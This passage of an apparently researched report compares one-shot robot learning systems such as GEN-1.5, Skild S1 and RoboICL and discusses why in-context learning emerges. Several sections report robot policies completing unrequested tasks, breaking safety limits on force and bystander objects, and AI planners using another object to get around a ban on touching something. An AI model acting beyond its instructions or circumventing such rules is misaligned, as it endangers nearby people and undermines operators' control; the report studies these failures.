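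The phrase "used in this way" also does not exclude ordinary uses of a dustpan. Generalist recorded people in thousands of homes, and some of them probably swept dirt onto a dustpan and emptied it into a bin. Replacing the dirt with a block and the bin with a bowl is a smaller step than working out how to use a dustpan from scratch. The search is therefore reasonable evidence that the robot combined familiar things in a new way, but weak evidence that any of the movements were new.

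Generalist could run a better search of its existing data. Its recordings include the paths of both grippers, so software could look for moments when one gripper pushes something toward the other, and the second gripper then rises and tilts. For the sheet of paper, the company says only that, to the best of its knowledge, the pretraining data contained no such task in that setting. People often take a lid or a napkin off a dish before putting something in it, and a search for paper and blocks would miss those cases.

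### What can selected videos prove?

Generalist published these cases as videos and did not report how often they occurred. It writes that the robot "sometimes" puts the paper back, uses two hands on the lid or sorts the blocks, which could mean one attempt in three or one in fifty.

If a behavior occurs in a fraction $q$ of attempts, the chance of seeing it at least once in $n$ attempts is

$$1-(1-q)^n$$

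A behavior that occurs in 2% of attempts has about an 87% chance of appearing at least once in 100 attempts. A company that films all its tests will therefore capture some rare behaviors on video.

Even if the behavior is rare, a single unedited run is good evidence that the model can load a block onto a dustpan, carry it to a bowl and tip it in, because random movements would almost never produce that sequence. It doesn't show that the robot would do so reliably when the brush is missing. The selection may also leave out attempts in which the robot improvised badly, for example by squashing the banana or knocking over the bowl while removing the paper.

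It is also unclear how much the brush demonstrations contributed, because Generalist has not reported what the pretrained model does in these scenes without them. The ten-task averages lack the same comparison.

### When an extra action is unwelcome

The robot had to take the paper off the bowl to put the block in, but it also put the paper back, which the task didn't require. That was helpful if the paper was there to keep dust out, but a nuisance if someone was about to add a second block. Sorting blocks by color would also be useful in a playroom but a mistake in a factory where every kit needs one red block and one blue one. Demonstrations of putting a single block into a single bowl don't show what the user wants in these cases.

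When Generalist released GEN-1, it discussed this problem in a passage on alignment, which means making a model do what its users want. It listed some actions that had emerged from pretraining, such as shaking a bag to settle an object inside it, reorganizing misplaced items and reaching for falling objects. It pointed out that these actions have real physical consequences. Reaching for a falling cup may save it, but is dangerous if a person is reaching for the cup too.

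Generalist concluded that emergent behavior can be a strength but "at times a liability". It also argued that what counts as success in robotics depends on the task, the workflow and the user, and that what a robot should not do may matter more than what it must do. The company said it aimed to improve its methods for steering models toward the behavior users want. Its GEN-1.5 announcement describes improvisation as more frequent and more sophisticated than in GEN-1, but doesn't discuss whether it could be a liability or report any test for unwanted actions.

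### Fewer gradient steps, more improvisation

Generalist also found that improvisation is stronger with fewer fine-tuning steps. It tentatively suggests that a lightly adapted model stays closer to its pretrained state, so it can draw on a wider range of behaviors when something unexpected happens. The company gives no measurements, and the paper example, which used one step, is the only improvised case for which it reports fewer than ten steps.

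This finding suggests a trade-off between flexibility and doing only what the demonstrator showed. Generalist does not draw this inference, but a simple example shows why it is plausible. Suppose that, when the bowl is covered, the pretrained model is equally likely to follow the demonstrated motion or do something else, and that each gradient step multiplies the odds in favor of the demonstrated motion by 1.5. After one step, the robot does something else 40% of the time. After ten steps, the odds are about 58 to 1, and it does something else less than 2% of the time. Extra training would therefore suppress helpful actions that nobody demonstrated, such as taking off the paper, along with unwanted ones, such as rearranging objects that the user wanted left alone.

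A direct test would be to fine-tune the model for 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 steps and run each version in two kinds of scene. In the first, the robot could finish the task only by departing from the demonstrations. In the second, it could finish by following them, but nearby objects, such as a row of unsorted blocks, might prompt it to do something else. Counting the departures in each kind of scene would show whether useful and unwanted improvisation decline together as fine-tuning increases.

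### Robots that act without an instruction

Nobody outside Generalist has tested GEN-1.5 for unrequested actions, but researchers have measured them in other robot models. In *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act*, Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026) gave six robot policies an empty instruction in a simulated kitchen where ten tasks were possible. The policies included π0.5 and two versions of GR00T N1.7. Each policy ran 200 times, from slightly different starting positions. The arm counted as holding still if it stayed within 5 cm of its starting point, touched nothing and completed no task.

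No policy held still in any attempt. Five of the six completed a task that nobody had requested in 30.5% to 94.0% of attempts. The highest rate was for π0.5, which most often put a bowl on a plate. The sixth, SmolVLA, completed a task in only 2.5% of attempts, but it touched the stove first in 198 of its 200 attempts.

The usual success rate counts only the task that each starting position belonged to, and π0.5 completed that task in 9% of its attempts with an empty instruction. Someone who saw only this figure might wrongly assume that the robot had mostly done nothing.

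Jang and colleagues trace the problem to the training data. Every recording starts with an instruction and ends when the task is complete, and some developers delete the moments when the robot is still. The training data therefore contains no examples of waiting, and the policy outputs actions for any input.

Instructions affected which task the robot performed. When the researchers named a different task in the same scene, the two GR00T policies completed it in 92% and 96% of attempts. But when the instruction was impossible, such as "eat the cream cheese", both policies still moved the robot every time, and they completed another task in 61% and 73% of attempts.

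The researchers tried three remedies:

- Adding the sentence "if no task is given do not move" to the instruction stopped none of the policies, and three of them completed more unrequested tasks than before.
- A software gate compared the policy's first planned movements with those it would make for an empty instruction, and held the arm still if they were nearly the same. This worked for five policies. With π0.5, it blocked 22% of genuine instructions and let through 34% of attempts with the nonsense instruction "xxx".
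- Fine-tuning GR00T N1.7 to hold still when it had no task eliminated unrequested completions for empty, vague and nonsense instructions, although the arm often drifted. When the instruction named an object that wasn't there, the robot still completed some task in 66% to 70% of attempts.

Long fine-tuning may narrow what a robot does without teaching it to stay still when it has no instruction. One of the GR00T policies had trained for 5,000 steps on 200 demonstrations, far more steps than GEN-1.5 takes, and it still completed a task in 63% of attempts when the instruction was empty.

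GEN-1.5 could behave differently, because Generalist pretrained it on continuous spans of activity, which probably include people pausing, and because a demonstration may specify a task more firmly than a sentence does. But those spans also show people going straight on to the next chore. That might explain why the robot sometimes replaced the paper, since the model presumably kept producing actions after the block was in the bowl. Jang and colleagues used a single simulated kitchen and did not measure harm, so their percentages don't predict how often GEN-1.5 would act unasked.

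### Successful attempts that break safety rules

A robot can also complete the requested task but act unsafely while doing it. *SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) checked simulated runs against rules such as not pressing on anything with more than 200 newtons, not moving an object unrelated to the task more than 5 mm, and not tilting a carried object more than 15 degrees. Among policies that succeeded at over 90% of tabletop tasks, 18% to 28% of runs broke at least one rule. In harder kitchen tasks, 38% to 56% of successful runs did.

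Of these, moving a bystander object comes closest to an unrequested action. It happened in 9.7% of the tabletop runs to which the rule applied and 4.7% of the kitchen runs. In the kitchen, excessive force was much more common but typically lasted a fifth of a second or less.

The totals depend heavily on where Fan and colleagues set the limits. When they relaxed the limits to 500 newtons, 50 mm and 30 degrees and raised the limit on joint torque, the average share of successful runs that broke a rule fell from 19.6% to 2.4% on the tabletop and from 45.9% to 19.0% in the kitchen. Simulated contact forces can also be inaccurate. However, 4 of 26 successful runs in a small test on a real arm were unsafe, which suggests that the problem isn't only a product of simulation.

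Improvisation could make such rules harder to enforce. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026), a study of AI models that plan robot actions, found 137 cases in which a model tried to use another object to get around a ban on touching or directly acting on something. In one, it proposed pushing a cup with a cloth. These were written plans rather than movements, but pushing a cup with a cloth is much like sweeping with a banana.

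Fan and colleagues also tried to train π0.5 to behave more safely. They collected 607 pairs of its successful runs, where both runs in a pair started from the same position but only one was safe, and trained the model to prefer the safe runs. On new starting positions, the share of runs that broke no rules rose from 85.0% to an average of 90.8%, while the success rate fell from 99.5% to 98.7%. Training that rewarded only success could not have taught this preference, because both runs in every pair had succeeded. Generalist could use similar pairs to teach GEN-1.5 whether to put the paper back on the bowl, but the user would first have to say which ending was right.

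## Skild S1 and other one-demonstration systems, August to November 2026

Other robotics researchers welcomed GEN-1.5, but with reservations. Six days after its release, Skild AI announced a model that could follow a video of a task lasting up to ten minutes.

### Reception and funding

Ted Xiao, who had worked on Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics, was among the most enthusiastic. According to Li Yuan, he compared learning a task from one demonstration to a holy grail that roboticists had sought for years. He considered GEN-1.5 the best result of this kind so far, and said the sudden jump in ability reminded him of first using GPT-3.

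Radical Ventures, an investment firm with a financial interest in Generalist, wrote that researchers at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Nvidia and other labs had called GEN-1.5 the "GPT-3 moment for robotics", but it did not name the researchers. It also wrote that the model can learn tasks "not contained within its training data". Generalist itself claims only that it did not deliberately include the test tasks in that data.

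Jim Fan, who leads robotics research at Nvidia, was cautiously optimistic. He said that whether one demonstration is enough depends on how much the new task differs from the pretraining data. Li Yuan added that a robot that has already seen very similar zippers, jars and wallets may not be learning an unfamiliar task.

Paxton defined a GPT moment more broadly in a post on August 28, as the point when people who aren't robotics specialists can use a robot to solve their own problems. GEN-1.5 doesn't yet meet that standard, because Generalist has not announced any outside access. Paxton also wrote that GEN-1.5, Skild's S1 and models from Rhoda and Ant Group had together shown "conclusively" that in-context learning can scale to general robot manipulation. That seems too strong for GEN-1.5 and S1, since each company tested its own model and neither reported in its announcement how many attempts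 it ran.

In June, before GEN-1.5, Generalist raised $400 million in a round led by Radical Ventures. Bloomberg reports that the $2 billion valuation included the new money, so the company was worth $1.6 billion without it. *Generalist AI raises $400M at $2B valuation* (Dotson, 2026) reports that existing investors Nvidia and Bezos Expeditions took part again.

On August 24, five days after the GEN-1.5 announcement, Axios reported that Generalist had raised about $200 million more. The investment firm 8VC led the round, according to SiliconANGLE. 智东西's *Generalist AI融资超13亿，8VC领投* (2026) cites a US Securities and Exchange Commission filing showing that the company had raised about $198 million of a planned $208 million. The new valuation was higher than in June, but the company did not disclose the figure.

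### Skild S1: following a video for up to ten minutes

Skild announced S1 on August 25. The user records a video of a person doing a task, and S1 then controls a robot to do the same task, with no change to its weights. Skild started in 2023 and has raised far more money than Generalist, nearly $1.7 billion according to *Skild AI unveils S1 flagship robot foundation model* (Wessling, 2026).

Skild AI's *Introducing S1* shows the model potting a plant, cooking pancakes, making pour-over coffee and assembling a kit, and says that none of these tasks was in its training data. Each involves dozens of steps. For the plant, the team started recording a video at 9:16 one evening, finished it at 9:22, and had the robot working at 9:27. They had also spent 22 minutes moving furniture and setting up the scene.

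Skild trained S1 to follow demonstrations. During pretraining, a demonstration was the only description of each task, so the model had to use it to predict the right actions. The demonstration could come from a different scene, camera angle or body. Skild describes this as meta-learning, in which pretraining is the outer loop and the model adapts to the demonstration in the inner loop without changing its weights. S1 was explicitly trained for this ability, as BPP and RoboTTT were, so none of the three can be used to tell whether it would emerge without such training.

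The two companies also disagree about which data to use. Generalist relies mainly on data from handheld grippers, whereas Skild combines it with data from remote-controlled robots, first-person video and simulation. Skild reasons that data from remote-controlled robots is closest to what the robot will experience but is slow and expensive to collect, while video of people is plentiful but differs most from robot data. Skild says it spends three dollars on quality control for every dollar it spends on collecting data.

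Like GEN-1.5, S1 sometimes departs from its demonstration. When the video showed someone watering a plant with a watering can but the robot had only a cup of water, the robot used the cup. In another video, the demonstrator dropped an egg too early and made a mess, but the robot lowered its egg in a controlled way. Skild does not report how often S1 does this, a limitation shared by Generalist's selected videos.

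The pancake is a more interesting case because S1's training data may not have included any flipping. Deepak Pathak, Skild's chief executive, told Wessling that his team searched "all of our millions of hours of data" for flipping of any kind and found none. He did not describe how they searched. If they relied on written descriptions, as Generalist did in its own search, they could have missed some examples.

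### Video prompts compared with typed instructions

In its most useful experiment, Skild trained one set of policies to follow video demonstrations and another to follow language instructions, using from 1,000 to 100,000 hours of data. At each dataset size, both policies had the same data, computing power and architecture, except for the part that takes in the prompt.

| | Video demonstration | Language |
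|---|---|---|
| Familiar tasks, 1,000 hours | 43% | 53% |
| Unfamiliar tasks, 100,000 hours | 66% | 9% |

With little data, Skild's language policy worked better than its video policy on familiar tasks, as language had in Patel and colleagues' laundry test. With more data, the video policy became moderately better on familiar tasks too.

On unfamiliar tasks, the gap between prompting with a video and prompting with words was very large. A policy can follow "flip the pancake" only if its training connected those words to a movement, whereas a video shows the spatula sliding under the pancake and turning over. A video also shows the order of the steps, which a short instruction often leaves out.

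Skild doesn't give the wording of the language policy's instructions, so it's unclear how much of the gap comes from the video itself. An instruction like "pot the plant" leaves out nearly every detail, but the language policy would be much harder to beat if it were given a separate instruction for each step. In the RoboTTT experiments, a detailed instruction worked better than a video for assembling circuits from familiar parts. Video should have more of an advantage for an unfamiliar movement like flipping, but Skild does not report separate results for new movements and for new combinations of old ones.

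### Why 66% can't be compared with GEN-1.5's 59%

Skild's percentages are success rates per step. Whenever the robot failed a step, a person fixed the problem so the robot could attempt the next one. This is a sensible way to measure every part of a long task, because an early failure would otherwise keep the later steps from being tested. But it doesn't measure how often the robot finishes the whole task by itself.

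GEN-1.5's 59% is the share of short tasks it completed, and one such task could include several steps of the kind Skild counted. Twisting the lid off a jar, for example, could count as three: gripping the jar, turning the lid and lifting it off. If each step succeeded 84% of the time, the whole task would succeed about 59% of the time, so GEN-1.5's result could correspond to a per-step rate well above 66%. The comparable rate could also be below 66%, because Skild's steps came from tasks outside its training data and may have been harder.

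At the 66% per-step success rate, a robot would rarely finish a long task like those in the ten-minute videos. If a task had 24 steps and each succeeded independently, the robot would complete it about once in 21,000 attempts. To finish half the time, it would need a rate of about 97% per step. The full S1 model may be much better, since the 66% comes from an experiment on a filtered part of Skild's data, and S1 also retries some failed steps. The video tasks may also have been easier than the test tasks. Skild gives no completion rate for the four long tasks, so a customer can't tell whether the robot can make coffee unattended.

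### Five levels of change in the scene

Skild also tested how far the objects could move before the policies failed. It used a familiar task with little variety in its training data, and changed the scene in five levels:

- L1 kept the same objects in the same places.
- L2 randomly moved every object by 15 cm and turned it by 30 degrees.
- L3 increased this to 30 cm and 45 degrees.
- L4 replaced every object with a different one that serves the same purpose, and changed heights by about 15 cm.
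- L5 arranged the objects so that the robot had to do half of its actions with the other arm.

In the first test, the levels measured how much the scene differed from the training data. The language policy handled small differences well, but at L5 its performance fell by up to three times as much as the video policy's. A new video can show a plan that suits the new arrangement, while the language instruction stays the same wherever the objects are.

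The second test measured how well the robot performed as the scene differed more from the demonstration in the prompt. The video policy did well through L4, including with substituted objects, and got much worse only at L5. This suggests that S1 depends on the demonstrator's overall plan but doesn't just retrace the demonstrator's path. A user could probably keep the old video after moving a coffee machine a few centimeters, but should record a new one after moving it to the other side of the robot. Generalist has published nothing this systematic about GEN-1.5.

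### Is one demonstration worth 380?

The same experiments led to Skild's most quoted estimate, that one demonstration in the prompt is as effective as about 380 used for fine-tuning. The company fine-tuned its language policy on 1 to 2,000 remote-controlled demonstrations of the unfamiliar tasks, then interpolated between the amounts it had tested to estimate how many the policy needed to match the video policy's 66%. With 2,000 demonstrations, the fine-tuned policy reached 86%.

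NVIDIA, which supplied the computing infrastructure for S1, says collecting 380 examples could take a person 50 to 100 hours. That is about 8 to 16 minutes per example, including any time for resetting the scene. If the estimate is right, replacing this work with one video would save a lot of money, at least when 66% per step is good enough.

But the 380 figure depends on the policy that Skild fine-tuned, which started at only 9% on these tasks, so it doesn't apply generally. GEN-1.5 reached 83% with about 50 demonstrations per task, though on much shorter tasks. A base model that adapts faster would need fewer demonstrations to match the prompt, even if the prompt worked just as well. Skild also doesn't report fine-tuning the video policy, so its results don't show whether prompting and fine-tuning work better together.

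The company argues that the main purpose of pretraining is in-context learning, citing research in which policies trained from scratch matched fine-tuned foundation models once they had enough data for a task. That may be true for someone with hundreds of hours of recordings, but with less data, pretraining can help fine-tuning a great deal, as GEN-0's rise from 19% to 64% on three tasks shows.

S1 also appears closer to commercial use than GEN-1.5. NVIDIA reports that Skild has more than 60 deployment partnerships and an annual revenue run rate of $100 million, and Skild says S1 is already in use with commercial partners. But most of that business must predate S1, because the company reached this level ten months after its first deployment. Pathak told Wessling that the technology was not quite ready for people's homes.

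### Rhoda and Ant Group

The other two companies on Paxton's list also use video. Rhoda, a Silicon Valley startup, had shown in-context learning from human demonstrations earlier in 2026. Its base model learned from years' worth of first-person and third-person video. Ant Group's robotics team, Robbyant, developed LingBot-VA 2, and Paxton praises the team for doing its research in the open. He gives no success rates for either model, so his post alone isn't enough to compare them with GEN-1.5 or S1.

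### RoboICL: a general-purpose model reads the demonstration

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released on September 3, is a general-purpose model rather than a robot policy, but people soon found that it could specify a robot's movements directly. Williams (2026) reported in *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* that it was briefly the top-rated model on RoboDojo, a set of simulated tasks for a two-armed robot. In *RoboICL*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026) then gave the model robot demonstrations as prompts, without changing its weights.

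Their system sends GPT-6 Astra a description of the task, selected moments from a demonstration, a record of what the robot has done so far, and the current camera images. The model returns 5 to 25 small movements. Ordinary software checks that these are within limits, works out the joint positions and moves the robot. It then records the new images and how much of the planned movement the robot carried out, and queries the model again.

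RoboICL averaged 50.64 out of 100 over 30 simulated tasks, compared with 33.68 for the best competing system in the paper. These are progress scores, not success rates, and give credit for unfinished tasks. The average includes seven tasks that Liu and colleagues stopped evaluating and scored as zero. By October 1, a newer system had raised the best competing score to 39.56, according to 机器之心's *看一遍就会，三星&上交提出RoboICL新方法，GPT-6 Astra多项机器人操控评测全面领先* (2026).

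Much of RoboICL's improvement must come from better memory and a different way of controlling the arms, rather than from demonstrations. On eight tasks for which no demonstrations were available, it scored 20 points higher than RoboDojo's own system for controlling robots with GPT-6 Astra. On the other tasks, where it usually had a demonstration, the gain was only slightly larger, at about 23 to 27 points depending on the category.

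Liu and colleagues also tested the same system with and without a demonstration, a comparison that is missing for GEN-1.5. On a separate set of ten tasks, one demonstration raised the average score from 45.60 to 60.60. Two tasks accounted for more than the entire gain, as tower building rose from 16 to 100 and clothes folding from 4 to 84. Scores on the other eight fell slightly on average, and sorting objects into classes dropped from 100 to 71. The individual scores are rough because each task had only five layouts, but they show how an average can hide large differences in how much a demonstration helps.

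Part of the drop may come from a shorter record of the robot's own past actions. GPT-6 Astra could take only 50 images per request, so adding a demonstration reduced the number of past actions in the prompt from 25 to 12. In a test on four tasks, splitting the images evenly between the demonstration and past actions gave a score of 80.25, while giving nearly all of them to the demonstration gave 60.75. GEN-1.5 faces the same trade-off in its 30-second window.

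On a real robot arm, the average progress score over three tasks rose from 14.45 without a demonstration to 63.33 with one and 78.89 with three. Each condition had five trials per task. After three demonstrations, the robot folded a familiar towel perfectly but scored 40 with a larger one, apparently because it followed the demonstrated motion too closely instead of adapting it to the new size.

The biggest practical problem is speed. In the tower-building task with one demonstration, each request to GPT-6 Astra took about 47 seconds on average and produced at most one second of movement. A simulator can be paused during that delay, but a real object, such as a marker rolling off a table, keeps moving. GEN-1.5 produces 100 actions per second, so it is much better suited to such tasks. Williams quotes one researcher who thinks a single large model could eventually handle both reasoning and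 movement, and another who doubts it because such models react too slowly and are too big to run on a robot.

A broader test of the same model supports Fan's caution about GEN-1.5. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) let GPT-6 Astra study the training data of several robot benchmarks and choose what to keep in its context. The model matched or beat the best published results in most of 12 settings, but the benefit of studying the data depended on how closely it covered the test tasks.

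### Demonstrations that include force

*Contact Trajectory Prompting*, from October, describes a prompt made of the gripper's path, the forces and torques on both fingertips, and maps of how each fingertip deforms. The prompt includes force because two people can wipe a table along the same path, one gently and one hard, and a video of their hands may look almost identical. It contains no images. The robot uses its cameras and touch sensors only while performing the task, to find out where it is and what it is touching.

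Much like BPP, the policy trained on pairs of recordings of the same behavior, so it learned to follow demonstrations explicitly. The tests covered familiar kinds of task (wiping, turning and inserting things) but used nine objects that were not in the training data. For each trial, the robot received one demonstration recorded on the test object. It succeeded in 78.7% of 108 trials, while a version of BPP with the same force and touch measurements succeeded in 65.7%. If the trials were independent, chance would produce a gap this large about 3% of the time.

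The best evidence that force matters comes from wiping. The training data contained only light and heavy wiping, but when the researchers demonstrated a medium force, the robot pressed with a force in between. When the prompt contained only the path, the robot could not keep the three force levels distinct. When the researchers raised or lowered the object by 2 cm, the robot succeeded 95.8% of the time with live touch sensing and 20.8% without it. Fitting connectors into sockets remained difficult, and the robot succeeded in only 4 of 12 attempts with one connector.

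This experiment also compares prompting and fine-tuning more fairly than Generalist's did, because both methods used the same single demonstration. After fine-tuning, π0.5 had a success rate of 37.0% and a smaller policy 40.7%, both well below either prompted system. This is consistent with Generalist's report that a prompt sometimes beats a few gradient steps. But only the prompted policies had previously been trained to learn from a single demonstration.

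Generalist does not say whether GEN-1.5's prompts include force measurements. If they don't, a prompt would probably work better for stacking cups than for scrubbing a pan.

*MatchingPolicy* (She, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses existing vision models to match points on a new object to the corresponding points on the demonstrated one, such as the handles of two mugs. A separate policy, trained on more than 150,000 simulated trajectories, then adapts the movement from one or two demonstrations. This addresses the main weakness of Instant Policy, which had trouble with differently shaped objects, but it requires three calibrated depth cameras around the table.

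### How the systems compare

| System | Prompt | Tasks shown | Trained to follow demonstrations? | Public release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEN-1.5 | A clip of 3 to 12 seconds, usually with actions | Short tasks, and two in a row | No, according to Generalist | Announcement and videos |
| Skild S1 | A video of a person | Up to ten minutes | Yes | Announcement and videos |
| RoboICL | Camera images and robot actions | Short and multi-stage tabletop tasks | No robot-specific training | Paper, code and recorded runs |
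| *Contact Trajectory Prompting* | Gripper path, force and touch | Wiping, turning and inserting | Yes | Paper |
| MatchingPolicy | One or two demonstrations, as matched 3D points | Tabletop tasks | Yes | Paper |

S1's clearest advantage over GEN-1.5 is task length. A ten-minute demonstration is 20 times as long as GEN-1.5's whole context window, so GEN-1.5 would need a longer memory, or an operator who keeps swapping prompts, to attempt the same thing. S1's prompts are also easier to make because they require only a camera, but they lack the recorded actions in GEN-1.5's usual prompts.

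How GEN-1.5 got this ability is more unusual than the ability itself. Skild S1 and the two smaller policies were trained on demonstrations paired with the actions that should follow. Liu and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra no such robot training, but it was already a very capable in-context learner with text and images. Generalist reports the same kind of ability in GEN-1.5, a much faster model pretrained on physical activity.

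## Why one-shot learning might emerge from pretraining

Generalist says it did not train GEN-1.5 for one-shot learning, which appears to come directly from pretraining. The company used no meta-learning, architectural changes aimed at in-context learning, extra training objectives to encourage improvisation, or special software for packing examples into the context window.

Packing means filling the context window with several examples of one task during training, so that a model can use the earlier examples to lower its error on the later ones. *Large Language Models as General Pattern Machines* (Mirchandani, Xia and colleagues, 2023) counts this as explicit training for in-context learning.

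If Generalist's description is accurate, nobody deliberately trained the model to learn from one demonstration, but it may have picked up the ability from the recordings anyway. Generalist says the cause is hard to pinpoint and suggests two possibilities, both based on research on language models. It has not reported testing either one.

### Activities that come in bursts

Words tend to come in clusters, a property called burstiness. A surname might appear ten times on one page of a newspaper and then not again for a month. Generalist's first suggestion is that physical activity is bursty too.

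Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022), in *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, tested its effect on transformers, the type of network behind GPT-3. Each training sequence had eight pairs of a handwritten character and its number, followed by one more character whose number the network had to predict. With letters standing for the handwritten characters, a bursty sequence might be:

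> K 412, M 87, K 412, T 1033, M 87, R 6, K 412, M 87, K ?

The network can get the answer, 412, in two ways. It can store the number for K in its weights, since that number is the same throughout training, or it can copy the number that followed K earlier in the sequence. In a sequence without bursts, K usually appears only at the end, so there is nothing to copy and the network has to use its weights.

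Chan and colleagues tested which way a network had learned by giving it four examples each of two characters it had never seen, with one character randomly assigned the number 0 and the other 1. The network's weights held no information about these characters, so it could do better than chance only by using the examples. Networks trained on more bursty sequences did better on this test and worse at recalling numbers from training.

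The training data needed many different, rare characters as well as bursts. This is probably because memorizing a thousand rare characters takes a long time, so looking back reduces the error sooner.

A network that only looks back would be of little use, because it also needs permanent knowledge. Chan and colleagues found that one network could have both abilities if a few characters were very common and most were rare. They used a Zipf distribution, in which the probability of the character with popularity rank $x$ is

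$$p(x)\propto\frac{1}{x^{\alpha}}$$

The best balance was at $\alpha=1$, which is roughly the value for natural languages. At that value, the most common of the experiment's 12,800 characters makes up about 10% of the data, and the 10,000th most common makes up about 0.001%.

Physical activity plausibly has both properties. Someone who staples one document often staples several, then doesn't touch the stapler for a week. Picking things up and putting them down is very common, while unzipping a pencil pouch is rare. But Generalist says only that its data "may exhibit" this structure. It could check by comparing how often an activity recurs within 30 seconds with the activity's overall frequency.

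Consecutive characters in the experiment were also unrelated, so the network had always trained on sequences that jumped from one thing to another. GEN-1.5 trained on continuous recordings, which never contained the kind of jump that a physical prompt does. Burstiness might explain why a model learns to use earlier context, but not why it would do so across a sudden change of scene.

The network's architecture also matters. Chan and colleagues trained recurrent networks on the same data, and these never did better than chance on new characters. Recurrent networks are an older design that compresses past inputs into a fixed-size memory. Generalist has not said what kind of network GEN-1.5 is.

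### Work that repeats itself

Generalist also suggests that physical work contains natural cycles, and that the model learned to detect and continue them. Two of the company's founders, Pete Florence and Andy Zeng, coauthored *Large Language Models as General Pattern Machines*, an earlier paper that studied this ability in language models.

In one experiment, Mirchandani and colleagues guided a robot arm by hand through a table-sweeping motion for 20 to 30 seconds. They converted the arm's positions to a list of whole numbers from 0 to 100, gave a language model the first two-thirds, and had it predict the rest. Larger models generally made better predictions. In another test, they gave a model the positions for two loops drawn on a whiteboard, and it generated the positions for a third.

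The models had no training on robot movements and received no description of the task. They also did not depend entirely on familiar symbols. The best model solved 85 of 800 visual puzzles written as grids of digits, and still solved about 44 on average when the researchers replaced the digits with randomly chosen pieces of text.

A model could learn a similar habit from a warehouse recording. Suppose a worker puts a bottle into a crate every five seconds, so a 30-second span shows six bottles. To predict how the hand will move for the sixth, the model can use the previous five, which show where the crate is and how the worker turns each bottle.

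But continuing a cycle is easier than following a physical prompt. The sweeping and drawing tests were open-loop, and the model only had to repeat the same motion in the same place. After a prompt, the robot has to perform the task with objects in other positions. GEN-1.5 could also use a clip from a simulator as a prompt, though the clip looks unlike anything in its pretraining. If that works reliably, the model must be doing more than extending the most recent movements, but Generalist has not published a success rate for simulator prompts.

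### Do repetitive recordings amount to training for imitation?

When a span contains the same task twice, ordinary next-action prediction is almost the same as the one-shot training that Duan and colleagues designed in 2017. The worker's actions with the first bottle serve as the demonstration, and the model predicts the worker's actions with the second. Duan and colleagues paired demonstrations deliberately, whereas here the pairs occur because the worker repeats the task.

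Even if such repetition is uncommon, a large dataset would contain a lot of it. GEN-1 was pretrained on more than 500,000 hours of data. If 5% of that time (a guess) showed a task repeating within half a minute, there would be 25,000 hours of repetition, or three million 30-second spans. That is about 2,700 times as many as the 1,098 trajectories that Fu and colleagues recorded to train ICRT.

So "not explicitly trained" can be true even if the data trained the model to imitate. That explanation would make the result easier to understand without making it less useful. It would also give other companies a practical way to build this ability, by recording long stretches of repetitive work and training on spans long enough to include several cycles.

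This may not be the whole explanation. Accidental pairs vary much less than deliberate ones, because the same person repeats the task in the same place with the same tools. They also would not teach a model to transfer a task from a person's kitchen to a robot's table.

ICRT also did much worse when its training loss included the prompt's actions, which suggests that ordinary prediction can hinder imitation. GEN-1.5's pretraining presumably included the actions of every cycle, so it should have had the same problem. Perhaps much more data overcomes it, but nobody has shown this for robots.

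### Recognizing a task or learning one

A model can use a demonstration to recognize which familiar task to do or to learn something new. *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context* (Pan, Gao and colleagues, 2023) calls these task recognition and task learning, and separates them in language models by changing the answers in the prompt.

One of their tasks was to judge whether a movie review is positive or negative. In the recognition test, they assigned the answers in the prompt at random, so a glowing review might have the label "negative". These examples show what kind of task it is, but not which answer goes with which review. In the learning test, they replaced "positive" and "negative" with arbitrary symbols and removed the instructions, so the model could succeed only by learning from the examples what each symbol meant.

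Across 16 datasets, even small models could recognize tasks. The smallest GPT-3 model beat random guessing by about ten percentage points after eight examples with random answers. Larger models and more examples barely improved this score but greatly improved task learning. With 16 examples, the largest GPT-3 model did equally well whether the answers were the normal ones or arbitrary symbols.

GEN-1.5's published one-shot results look more like recognizing a familiar task than learning a new one. Opening a jar and stacking cups are everyday tasks, and as Li Yuan points out, a few seconds of demonstration cannot teach grasping from scratch.

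But a task can be new even when every movement in it is familiar. Suppose the demonstrator taps a cup twice with a marker and then lays the marker to the left of the cup. A robot that only recognizes familiar tasks would probably put the marker in the cup, while one that copied the taps would have learned an arbitrary rule, much like the rules involving symbols in Pan and colleagues' test.

Pan and colleagues acknowledge that what they call task learning may itself be an advanced form of recognition, in which a model matches a new pattern to concepts it already has.

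### How many tasks does a model need to see?

*Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós, Paul and colleagues, 2023) studied the same question in a setting simple enough to calculate the best possible prediction. Each task is a hidden list of eight numbers, $w$. The model receives up to 16 example inputs $x$ with their outputs, $y=w\cdot x$ plus noise, and has to predict the output for a new input. The researchers varied the number of different tasks in the training data.

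A model trained on few tasks can do well on them by treating every prompt as one of the tasks it knows. In a version with a single hidden number, let the known tasks be $w_1,\dots,w_M$ and the variance of the noise be $\sigma^2$. The best estimate is then an average of the known values, weighted by how well each fits the examples:

$$\hat w=\frac{\sum_i e_i\,w_i}{\sum_i e_i},\qquad e_i=\exp\!\Big(-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_j (y_j-w_i x_j)^2\Big)$$

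A model that can handle new tasks should instead estimate $w$ from the examples directly. Ridge regression does this:

$$\hat w=\frac{\sum_j x_j y_j}{\sum_j x_j^2+\sigma^2}$$

Suppose the known tasks are $w=-1$ and $w=1$, the noise variance is 0.25, and a new task has $w=3$. After one example with $x=1$ and $y=3$, the first method gives almost exactly 1, the nearest known task. Ridge regression gives 2.4. After three more such examples, the first method still gives 1, while ridge regression gives 2.82.

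Real transformers moved from one behavior to the other as the number of training tasks grew. In the main experiment, the threshold was between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks. Adding more data from the same tasks made the model stick more closely to the tasks it knew when the number of tasks was below the threshold, while above it the added data made the model better at new tasks.

By analogy, a robot model below the threshold would watch an unfamiliar task and competently do the nearest familiar one. BPP's laundry test did not include unfamiliar tasks, but after training on only three folds, the robot sometimes did a different fold from the one in the demonstration. Patel and colleagues likewise report that a model needed a minimum variety of training tasks to follow prompts for new ones, and that this minimum differed between drawing and household tasks.

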